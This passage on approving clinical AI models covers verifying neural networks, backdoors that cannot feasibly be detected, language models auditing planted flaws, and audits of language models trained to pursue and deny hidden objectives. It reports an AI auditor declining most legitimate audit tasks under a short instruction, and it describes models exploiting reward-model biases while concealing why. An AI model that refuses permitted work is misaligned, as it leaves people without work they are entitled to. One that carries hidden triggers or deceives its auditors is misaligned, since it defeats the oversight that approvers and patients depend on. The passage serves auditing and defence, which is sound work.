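Neural networks have an advantage on images, sound and text, but nobody can read their weights as a set of graphs. Nusrat and Nusrat did, however, have an AI system read the weights of small networks. In formal verification, a program analyzes the weights. The user supplies the network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. The program then proves that the condition holds for every input in the region, finds a counterexample (an input that violates it), or runs out of time.

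Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, whose units, like those in the radiotherapy example, pass on only positive sums. If the verifier knows which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. Verification is difficult because different inputs activate different units.

The spinal cord unit described earlier shows how a verifier deals with this. Its sum is 2.0 times the shortfall in the cord limit, in tens of gray, minus 0.6. For all shortfalls from 0 to 2 Gy, the sum lies between −0.6 and −0.2, which proves that the unit outputs zero without the verifier trying any requests. From 4 to 6 Gy, the sum lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the unit is always active. From 2 to 4 Gy, the unit could be active or inactive, so the verifier splits the range at 3 Gy and treats each half separately. A network with 32 such units has up to 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, combinations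 of active and inactive units, but good bounds can rule out most of them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine bounds and splitting in this way.

#### Why the specification must be exact

A program can check only a condition that someone has written down exactly. "Escalate when the jawbone makes the plan impossible" could become a requirement that the score be positive for every request in which the coverage goal is at least 0.3 Gy above the jawbone limit, the forced jawbone volume is at least 0.4 cc, and all other inputs lie within their stated ranges. Someone has to choose those margins and ranges. Similarly, a program cannot check "Escalate unusual requests" until someone defines "unusual".

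Nobody can write down which pixel values amount to a tumour, so specifications for image classifiers usually start from one correctly labelled image and require the label to stay the same under small changes. A proof of this covers only close variants of that image, not the next patient's scan. Domain experts may find other kinds of specification more useful. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components. One specification requires the prediction to move in a set direction when certain inputs change, and another requires it to stay within a set range when the inputs lie within given ranges.

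Verification is therefore like questioning from outside in that someone has to think of the question, though one answer can cover infinitely many cases. A verifier checks only the specification it receives, so a network could pass the jawbone specification and still ignore the spinal cord. The graphs of an additive model, by contrast, can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated.

#### How hard verification is, and what tools can handle

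Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that could quickly decide whether a network meets any given specification would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast general method.

One of these problems is 3-SAT. It gives a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three yes/no statements to be true, and asks whether any set of answers satisfies them all. A single ReLU unit can represent a condition on three inputs that are each 0 or 1:

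1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

The result for each condition equals 1 if any of its three inputs is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Adding up these results gives the number of conditions satisfied, and extra units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that looks for an input satisfying every condition is then solving the 3-SAT problem. Ladner and colleagues describe 100 networks that encode such problems, half of them solvable. The competition uses these networks to check whether verifiers give correct answers.

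The competition results are a better guide for an approver than NP-completeness to what a tool can do with a particular network, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. Networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, though the largest network's inclusion as a benchmark does not mean that a tool proved anything about it. In 2026 the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

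Smaller networks have become much easier to verify. One benchmark uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Verifying a property of these networks originally took from seconds to days, and the 2026 competition allowed about two minutes. The radiotherapy networks of Nusrat and Nusrat are smaller still, with 433 to 4,801 parameters, so a department verifying one might find it harder to write the specification than to produce the proof.

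Image classifiers remain difficult to verify, even when developers train them specifically to make robustness provable. Ladner and colleagues report tests on six such classifiers. The winning tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and left 2,994 unfinished, including 14% of the checks on one network. Another network labelled 84% of images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66% that the label was correct and would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range.

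Verifiers can also have bugs. The competition recorded one result from the winner that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 955 such results from the worst entrant. The organisers want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check.

### Hidden triggers that efficient examination cannot find

A dishonest developer can make examination much harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company plants a hidden backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by altering it very slightly. The bank tests the classifier on its own records and finds it accurate.

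Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can add such a trigger to any model so that questioning from outside cannot feasibly detect it. Even an examiner who can query both the original and altered models, choosing each question based on earlier answers, cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. Seeing some triggered applications does not let the examiner create another. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

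For some classes of model, inspection fails as well. An examiner with the complete weights and training data still cannot efficiently distinguish a model with a trigger from one that the developer trained honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two classes:

- Random Fourier features, a method that passes the inputs through randomly chosen waves and fits a simple model to the results. The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard.
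- ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard, which here means detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. They relate this to planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network.

"Efficiently" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An examiner with unlimited computing time could find the trigger.

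Some inspections are still useful despite these theorems. In an additive model, a trigger would have to appear in at least one graph, because the graphs are complete. A very narrow spike might be invisible at the printed scale, so an approver worried about fraud should also have a program scan the underlying values. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who plants a trigger only through the labels of training examples cannot get the kind of protection these theorems describe. An examiner with full access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger's rule by repeating the training. However, an approver rarely has any triggered examples, and the proof concerns reconstructing a trigger, not discovering that one exists.

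A formal proof is valid no matter who trained the model. If a verifier proves that no change of a certain size alters the decision on an application, no trigger of that size can work on that application. But for the model classes that the inspection theorems cover, a verifier cannot generally produce such proofs quickly. If it could quickly produce them for honest models, its success or failure would reveal which models contained a trigger.

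Goldwasser and colleagues suggest controlling the training instead. The bank could supply the random numbers that training uses, or require proof that the company ran an agreed training procedure correctly. This is harder when the bank is paying for the company's expertise in designing the procedure. Adding random noise to each application can neutralise a trigger if the bank knows roughly how large the triggering changes are. A little further training does not reliably remove triggers, because a developer can build signature-based ones that survive it.

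#### Whether the lattice results of November 2026 matter

Continuous Learning With Errors is hard if certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a very short step between two of its points. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than earlier methods when the problems are extremely large. The algorithm could have weakened the theorem on random Fourier features.

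The theorem keeps its support despite the new algorithm. The algorithm applies to structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularities make encryption more efficient, while Continuous Learning With Errors rests on lattices in general, without that structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the findings. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen those systems' theoretical foundation. Shortly before the paper appeared, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) also described generic lattice problems as "apparently still standing" in *Now It Can Be Told*.

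The attack is impractical even on structured lattices. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explains that the attack needs lattices of far higher degree than the 256 to 1,024 used in current standards. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest standard versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

The other two assumptions do not depend on these results. Sparse principal component analysis is not a lattice problem. The theorem about questioning from outside needs only one secure signature scheme, so it would still hold if lattice-based signatures were broken, as long as some other scheme remained secure.

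## Experiments with flaws planted in clinical models

Researchers can measure how well an examination works by planting a flaw in a model, having someone who doesn't know about the flaw examine it, and comparing the examiner's report with what they planted. In November 2026, two groups released three such studies of clinical models. The examiners were large language models, which can work through a table of weights or write a hundred test cases in minutes. If they do this well, approvers could use them to read weights they can't read themselves, or to write the questions when they can only question a model from outside.

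### The dispute over reading weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the 17,253 weights of a small network and no tools. Astra correctly answered, with 99% confidence, that the network played the video game Breakout. Astra also changed 0.016% of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and its score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

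Critics objected that these two results do not belong together. Liu and Yang summarise the dispute in *Computation, not weight access* (2026). According to one critic, Honnibal, the headline merged reading the raw numbers of a small network with analysing a larger one by writing and running code. The difference matters because an agent that can run a network as often as it likes may find a good edit by trial and error, as Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi point out in *WeightBench* (2026). Their benchmark forbids or limits such runs. The strongest language models could still identify small networks and write working ones for simple games, but none could repair a language model nearly as well as conventional training does. In *Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Maier credits the original team with releasing every log, but notes that some of their eight experiments cover thousands of trials while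 others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, found a simpler explanation for most of the mathematics result. In 93% of its answers, the unedited model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Switching off its "thinking" mode, without changing any weights, raised its score from 7.6% to 48.6%, while the edit raised it to 51.7%. The edit helped mainly by stopping the repetition, so the higher score is weak evidence that Astra understood how the network does mathematics.

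Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, the weights of image networks with about 125,000 parameters to read without tools. Opus recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs whose usual order puts vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. When Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, Opus still grouped the outputs correctly but named them in the usual order, so it was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted. It also guessed CIFAR-10 for networks trained on photographs of fast food, and even for a network with scrambled weights. Opus did the arithmetic near the network's input and output correctly, but relied on memory to say what the results meant.

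Reading game networks seems to depend more on the weights themselves. Liu and Yang report that when the Alan Turing Institute repeated that experiment, success fell to chance once the weights were shuffled. Ahmed points out that the game prompts labelled what each input stood for, while the image prompts named only the colours red, green and blue. Clinical models are like the game networks in this way, because their inputs have names such as age or spinal cord limit.

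### How a network learns to ignore the jawbone

Nusrat and Nusrat planted the jawbone shortcut described earlier. Up to 5% of the target may receive less than the full dose, so if a 150 cc target contains 15.3 cc of jawbone, the treatment can spare at most 7.5 cc of the bone. At least 7.8 cc must then receive the full dose, which made the example request impossible.

Nusrat and Nusrat altered every training request that broke only the jawbone rule so that its coverage goal also exceeded the cap on the hottest spot. "Escalate" was still the correct label, so the training data contained no false answers. But a network that checks the cap already gets all these requests right. Training changes the weights to reduce errors, and a jawbone check would not reduce them further, so training does not push the network to develop one. All three networks with this flaw in the main experiment missed every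 request that broke only the jawbone rule.

The protocol's other three rules can disappear in the same way, so Nusrat and Nusrat also hid each of them behind a partner. In other networks, they used labels from an outdated rule to shift the spinal cord threshold by 3 Gy, or planted a trigger that sent a request naming a missing structure to automated planning if the target measured between 212 and 216 cc. They trained three networks for each flaw and three healthy ones, all with 433 parameters.

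Opus 5.5 received the protocol in ordinary language, the range of each input and the network's weights. It had no data and could not run code. It had to say whether the network followed the protocol, describe any deviation, and correct it with as few changes as possible. Nusrat and Nusrat checked each claim on about 420,000 requests.

| Planted flaw | Found by reading weights | Found by questioning | Found by a simple statistic |
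|---|---|---|---|
| One rule hidden behind another | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Cord threshold shifted by 3 Gy | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Reading the weights revealed 16 of 18 flaws (89%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 97%). It also revealed the hidden jawbone rule in all four larger networks, which had 1,377 or 4,801 parameters.

Opus might have guessed the flaw from the protocol alone, so Nusrat and Nusrat also sent it the instructions without the weights. In all three of these attempts, Opus named the jawbone rule as the most likely failure but predicted too many escalations instead of too few. With the weights, it got the direction right. It also named the correct rule in all nine networks with a flaw in one of the other three rules, while guessing the same rule every time would have been right for at most three of them.

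Opus's written answers show its calculation for the shifted threshold. From each cord unit's constant and weights, it worked out how large a shortfall in the cord limit switches the unit on (3 Gy for the unit described earlier). The first cord unit to switch on did so at a shortfall of 2.5 to 2.7 Gy in the networks with the shifted threshold, and at 0.03 Gy or less in all the other networks that had a cord unit.

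A short program can do the same sum. To find hidden rules, Nusrat and Nusrat measured the average size of the first-layer weights on each rule's inputs. These weights are small when the network never needed the rule during training, and this statistic identified the hidden rule in all 20 networks that had one, including pilot and larger networks. It did not reveal any of the shifted thresholds, which required the separate switch-on calculation. Nusrat and Nusrat chose both statistics knowing what they had planted, whereas Opus had to choose a suitable check itself. Still, every hidden rule and shifted threshold was visible in single units, so the experiment did not test whether a language model can find a flaw spread across many units.

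### Questioning the same networks

In a separate test, Opus received the protocol but no weights and could send a network up to three batches of 50 requests. It found all four kinds of hidden rule and the shifted threshold, each in one network. An audit took 1.8 to 3.0 minutes, while reading the weights of a 433-parameter network with the hidden jawbone rule took 15 to 26 minutes.

The protocol makes this kind of questioning easy because it lists four reasons to escalate. An examiner can write a request that breaks exactly one rule and see whether the network escalates it. A physicist could do the same by hand. The department's records don't include the combination that would reveal the flaw, but anyone who reads the protocol can construct it.

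The protocol doesn't help the examiner find the trigger in this way. Target volumes in the main test set ran from 80 to 400 cc and 20% of requests had a missing structure, so about 0.25% of requests fell in the trigger window. The chance that n random requests all miss a window containing a fraction p of requests is (1 − p)^n, so 150 requests would have about a 31% chance of including at least one in the window. If all 150 had a missing structure, the chance would rise to 85%, but the examiner would have no requests left for the other rules. Opus did find one trigger by questioning, but it described a window 4.5 times too wide. Its claim passed the authors' test only because they had sampled the true window densely.

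Checking the networks against a program that implemented the protocol worked better than either method. Nusrat and Nusrat ran all 21 networks on 399,528 requests in 0.4 seconds. Networks with a hidden rule or shifted threshold made at least 10,523 errors, while healthy ones made at most 3. Even the networks with triggers made 354 to 473 errors, although this test excluded the trigger window. A department that can write its protocol as code should run this test first, and formal verification could provide stronger assurance for networks this small. Most models that need approval can't be tested this way, because they were built for tasks where nobody can specify the right answer so exactly.

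### Two of five healthy networks cleared

An approver needs an auditor that can recognise a healthy model as well as a faulty one. Opus read the weights of five healthy networks in eight audits. It cleared two without being pressed for an answer, one after 16 minutes and the other after 38. It cleared a third when its time ran out and the researchers demanded a verdict, but called this "a tentative reading of the weights, not a checked result." Under the same pressure, it wrongly reported a flaw in the fourth, and its proposed repair would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth.

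With only five networks, the 95% interval for the share Opus can clear runs from about 12% to 77%. An automatic safety filter also made the task harder by interrupting five of the eight healthy-network audits, compared with only one of the 23 audits of networks with a hidden rule or a shifted threshold. Even so, clearing a network is a different kind of task from reporting a flaw, which required finding only one place where the network departed from the protocol. To clear a network, Opus had to rule out departures everywhere, and checking one unit at a time cannot do that.

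In a pilot experiment, Opus correctly reported that four networks ignored the jawbone rule, but it missed another serious flaw. The same networks failed to escalate 24% to 28% of requests that had a missing structure and no other fault. Nusrat and Nusrat had not planted this flaw. If a physicist had repaired the jawbone rule and then signed off on one of these networks, it would still have failed to escalate about one in four of those requests.

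Questioning did correctly clear the one healthy network on which Opus tried it, but a single network is little evidence.

### With a calculator, the weights added nothing measurable

Liu and Yang tested access to the weights separately from the ability to calculate. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks with 105 to 38,401 weights to predict death within a month. Most of the networks had ten clinical inputs and ten invented laboratory values. Because these values were invented, an auditor could not use medical knowledge to guess the relationships planted on them. In one relationship, each unit of a laboratory value above 6 added 0.9 to the log-odds of death. In another, the risk rose only when two laboratory values were both high.

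GPT-6 Astra had to explain each network and write a surrogate for it. Depending on the run, it had the weights and no tools, a calculator that held the weights, or a calculator that returned only the network's predictions. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as found if the surrogate gave it the right direction and at least half its true size.

| Access | 353 weights | 1,217 weights | 3,457 weights | 38,401 weights |
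|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no tools | 12 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | not tried |
| Weights and calculator | 3 of 3 | not tried | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Predictions and calculator | not tried | not tried | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra failed because, by its own account, it could not carry out the sweep it had planned. Instead, it calculated the slope at one typical patient and extended it in a straight line. The slope was correct, but a straight line cannot show a threshold further along. With a calculator, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks without one.

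The size of the network made no difference because the number of useful queries depends on how many inputs it has. A network with 38,401 weights still has only 20 inputs, and a program can vary each one across its range and test all 190 pairs in seconds. Anyone who has the weights can run the same tests, since they can compute the network's output for any input. For smooth functions of a few named inputs, querying the model was enough to find the planted flaws.

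Liu and Yang also planted a flaw by leaving many deaths of women farmers over 65 unrecorded in the training data, as could happen in real records when families take dying patients home. The network then underestimated these patients' log-odds of death by 1.60, which turns a true risk of 50% into 17%. With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without, and placed the age limit almost exactly. On a matching network trained with correct labels, it raised a false alarm in one of six runs, in which it had the weights.

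An approver should also know what instructions the auditor received. When the instruction was "Answer the user's request", Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks. One reason it gave was that a group's risk can't be judged too low without choosing a reference. With a longer instruction to choose the most defensible reference and continue, it declined none of 24. A reply that lists no problems may therefore be a refusal, and an approver should not count it as a clean report.

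### Stroke models with one flaw each

For their other study, Liu and Yang used models closer to those a hospital might receive. They trained eight on patients from the International Stroke Trial: a logistic regression, an additive model, a set of boosted decision trees and a neural network, each for two outcomes. They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy:

- Some copies underestimated the risk of a subgroup, such as patients aged 80 or over with one type of stroke, by 1.0 in log-odds.
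- Some reversed the effect of a known risk factor.
- Some had an abrupt step with no medical basis, such as a drop of 1.0 once systolic blood pressure passed 179.

The most dangerous of these flaws would barely affect measured accuracy. In one copy of the model, unconsciousness lowered the predicted risk of death or dependency. This affected only 1% of patients, but changed their log-odds by 3.85 on average, enough to turn a 90% risk into 16%.

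Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using a calculator that returned only predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, including all three on the model with the unconsciousness flaw. The three misses were all on the model with the weakest reversal, where a visual and spatial disorder multiplied the odds of death by about 1.3 in the clean model and 0.75 in the flawed one. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the 72 runs count as 24 independent tests, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

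Liu and Yang wrote a script that found the flaw in all 24 models. It searched for subgroups defined by up to three conditions, checked the direction of ten known risk factors, and looked for the largest jump in each input's average curve. Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script its list of risk factors. Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself, but its prompt also named the three kinds of flaw. Neither result shows what an auditor would find without knowing in advance what kinds of flaw to expect.

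### Why most reported problems failed the check

Astra reported 1,132 problems in these audits, though each model had at most one planted flaw. Liu and Yang had decided before the first run how to check the reports. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, and a reported reversal had to go in the wrong direction on average. A program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 655 of those (60%) failed.

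| Result of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but too small | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failures arose because boosted trees and the additive model compute their scores from step functions, so a curve that looks smooth overall is made of steps. Astra measured individual steps and reported them. The median small step was 0.15, which would raise a 20% risk to 22.5%. A physician would probably not delay an approval over that. The audits listed an average of 22.5 problems for the additive models and 19.0 for the boosted trees, but only 1.5 for the logistic regressions.

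The 164 reports that Liu and Yang could not find are more troubling. Some may hold for a narrow patient profile that Astra constructed, and others may be errors. These shares are less firm than the 60% because the authors sorted the failed reports after seeing the results and set no lower limit for the small-effects category.

Audits of clean models listed more problems than audits of flawed ones, an average of 17.3 against 10.0. Of the 24 audits of clean models, 21 listed at least one problem. An approver who rejected any model with a reported problem would reject almost every model.

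The planted flaw came first in the list in 68 of the 69 successful audits. Suppose an approver runs the 0.25 check on only the first problem and stops the model if that problem passes. This rule would have stopped the model in at least 68 of the 72 audits of flawed models and in 6 of the 24 audits of clean ones. If one model in ten had such a flaw, the rule would stop about 32 models in every 100, and about 9 of those would have the flaw. The other 23 would not all be false alarms, because a problem that passes the check is really in the model, but a physician would still have to decide whether it matters.

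Astra also listed relationships that medical knowledge would not predict. It listed 601 for the clean models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. After Liu and Yang discarded those that also failed on the training data, 33% held, about the same as the 30% that held from an ordinary regression search. An approver who reads that a model has discovered a new risk factor should ask for evidence from other patients before accepting the claim.

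### What explains the different results

Opus read networks of up to 4,801 parameters without tools, while Astra became unreliable at 3,457 weights. The kind of flaw probably explains more of this difference than the choice of language model does. A hidden rule in the radiotherapy networks left weak weights in one place, and each unit switched on at a point that Opus could calculate from two or three numbers. The units in the simulated networks respond gradually, and recovering the planted relationships required combining many of them. That takes thousands of multiplications, which a language model working in text can't do reliably without a calculator.

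Opus was also limited to 150 requests and had no way to calculate with the answers, while Astra's calculator could return predictions for a whole array of patients in one call, so a dozen calls could cover thousands. The detection counts do not support Liu and Yang's statement that questioning did worse than weight reading in the radiotherapy study. Questioning found every hidden rule and shifted threshold on which it was tried, and one trigger in three, the same share as reading. Its descriptions were less exact, and only 5 of its 11 claims held throughout the region they named. Both sets of results fit Liu and Yang's broader conclusion that the amount of calculation and questioning allowed matters more than whether the auditor can see the weights.

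All the auditors had help that an approver may not be able to give. In the radiotherapy study, Opus had a complete protocol. In the stroke study, Astra knew which three kinds of problem to look for, and most of the flaws were large. The models were also small, with at most 25 named inputs. A model that outlines tumours on a scan has millions of weights and takes images as input, so an auditor cannot fit its weights in a prompt or vary its inputs one by one.

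### Repairing three numbers out of 433

One clear advantage of reading the weights in the radiotherapy study was that Opus could repair the flaws it found. It removed all 16 flaws it had detected, changing a median of 3 of the 433 parameters. It corrected the shifted cord threshold by changing the constants of one to three units so that they switched on earlier. In 14 of the 16 repairs, no decision in the test set changed from right to wrong.

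The jawbone repairs were larger because the networks had no jawbone check to adjust. In one pilot network, Opus built a check from three units that had almost never been active. One compared the volume of jawbone in the target with the target's size, another compared the coverage goal with the jawbone limit, and the third switched on only when both conditions of the rule held. This edit changed 22 parameters.

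Conventional retraining fixed the same flaws in about three seconds and also fixed the triggers. But it needed 200,000 correctly labeled requests and changed 432 or all 433 of the parameters. A physicist can check a change to three numbers and know that the rest of the network is unchanged, whereas retraining might have changed any decision.

Opus also explained which units carried each rule. An approver could use such an explanation to judge how far a fault extends, but Nusrat and Nusrat did not score the explanations or test them by switching off the named units. The repairs are better evidence that Opus had found the cause, because random changes of the same number and size left an average error of 51% in the faulty region.

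Some of the repairs were dangerous because Opus occasionally wrote weights of 100,000 or more. These caused no trouble in the original tests, but hospitals may run networks in 16-bit arithmetic to save time, and that format can't hold numbers above 65,504. Two of the three jawbone repairs in the main experiment failed in this format. The network's score became undefined, and because an undefined score is not above zero, every request went to automated planning, including the impossible ones. A physicist who tests a repaired network should use the clinic's number format.

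Astra's repairs in the simulated networks were weaker. When Liu and Yang asked it to raise the log-odds for women farmers over 65 by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else unchanged, it added 0.8 for every patient. Its reasoning was mathematically sound, because the network's output changes smoothly with age and so cannot jump by 1.6 at the 65th birthday, and adding 0.8 everywhere minimizes the largest error for any patient. But the repair is useless, because it leaves half the original error in place and adds a new one for everyone else. With a calculator and a stated tolerance, Astra raised the group's log-odds by 1.48 to 1.49 and changed other patients' by about 0.2 on average. A simple script did slightly better in 0.2 seconds.

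### Using a language model's audit before sign-off

A physicist or physician can have a language model write test cases instead of writing every one themselves. Given the protocol, or a list of effects that would be medically wrong, the language model writes cases that each break one expectation. If the kind of fault is known, a script needs fewer resources and gives the same answer every time. The language model is more useful when nobody has written such a script, and the vendor doesn't have to share the clinical model's weights.

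Each reported problem should come with the queries that show it, so that a program can repeat them on the model and discard any problem that does not reappear. The approver then has to decide how large an effect must be to matter. A single threshold in log-odds is a poor test, because a shift of 0.25 moves a risk of 1% to about 1.3% but a risk of 50% to 56%. A physician might instead ask whether the shift would change any patient's treatment.

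An approver should treat an empty list of flaws with more care than a long one. The approver should check that the auditor finished its work, because when Opus ran out of time and researchers forced it to give a verdict, the verdict was either tentative or wrong. The auditor also needs a record on models known to be sound. By the rule of three, it would have to examine about 60 sound models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 5%. The radiotherapy study had five healthy networks, and the stroke study had eight clean models.

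## Experiments on language models with planted hidden behaviours

The stroke models had at most 25 named inputs, which an auditor could vary one at a time, but a language model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^50 possible prompts of ten tokens. The answers are also text, so a person or another model has to judge whether each one is wrong.

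A language model can also answer questions about itself, but the answers may be false. If a hospital asks a chatbot whether it treats men and women differently, the chatbot may say "no" only because it was trained on similar denials. Researchers who plant a behaviour in a language model often also train the model to deny it, to make the test more realistic.

Reading the structure is also harder. Qwen 2.5 7B, which Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied in *Interpretability without actionability*, produces 3,584 numbers for each token at each of its 28 layers, or about 100,000 numbers per token. None is labelled as an age or a dose, so a physician can judge them only after a tool has turned them into words.

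### Turning activations into words

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one layer as a sum of patterns called features:

activation ≈ constant + f₁ × direction₁ + f₂ × direction₂ + …

Each direction is a fixed list of numbers, and each f is the strength of one feature. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce the original activations while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses an autoencoder with about 16,000 features on a medical model, MedGemma 4B. About 77 features are active for each token, and together they explain all but 0.54% of the variation in the activations. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature.

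The formula resembles an additive model but is much less useful for approval. An additive model's graphs determine its answer, whereas a list of features describes only one layer, so an approver who read all 77 names would still not know how the later layers use those features.

Activation readers produce sentences instead of lists. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to turn an activation into text and a second to try to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the rebuilt activation close to the original, and the rebuilt activations capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

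This training does not directly reward true explanations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. They also tested whether an explanation described something the model used. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the explanation to mention a mouse, rebuilt the activation and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time.

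### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a single motive that produced dozens of odd behaviours. Language models often learn from a reward model, which scores their answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. An auditor succeeded by discovering that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models.

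Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This result is often cited in favour of inspecting a model's structure, but the losing team lacked the training data as well as access to that structure. Later experiments with AI auditors suggest that the training data mattered a great deal. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. It won 13% of the time alone and 42% when a second process pooled the findings of many agents. Sparse autoencoders helped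 when they had been trained on data that included the invented documents, but agents failed with an autoencoder trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that the autoencoder was partly a complicated way to search the training data.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a repeat of the game with tools trained only on general text. Agents with the new activation reader but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Agents that could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did well without seeing the activations. They did worse when they could also search the later training data, because they spent most of their searches there.

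The activation reader did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. An agent could get the model to put chocolate in an omelette by asking for a recipe. Questioning had already exposed this failure, and the reader helped the agent explain it by connecting the chocolate to reward models. A physician who saw the model avoid recommending a doctor would have enough reason to reject it for patient advice without knowing why it did so.

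*Diff Mining* (2026) found some of the same clues by looking for the tokens whose scores changed most during training. Its list for this model included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that appears in one of the biases) and "AI". But the biases were public by then, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that success by researchers who already know the answer is weak evidence that a method would work without that knowledge.

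### AuditBench and its 56 models

Testing tools on a single model cannot show which ones work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One version invents citations, another agrees with users who are wrong, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour, giving 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

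The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on each target model.

With plain chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all worked from outside, and all used a second language model to write many varied prompts:

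| Outside tool | What the target model has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Continue a plain text, with no conversation around it | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Write what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Continue an answer whose first words the auditor chose | 51.6% |

When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat. The improvement came from having many varied prompts, which a hospital can also get by asking a language model to write them.

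Five tools used the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders and an activation oracle. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Training that planted the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Change in success with inside tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of denials | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples of denials | less than 1 point |
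| Documents | Denials to imitate and admissions to avoid | −3.5 points |
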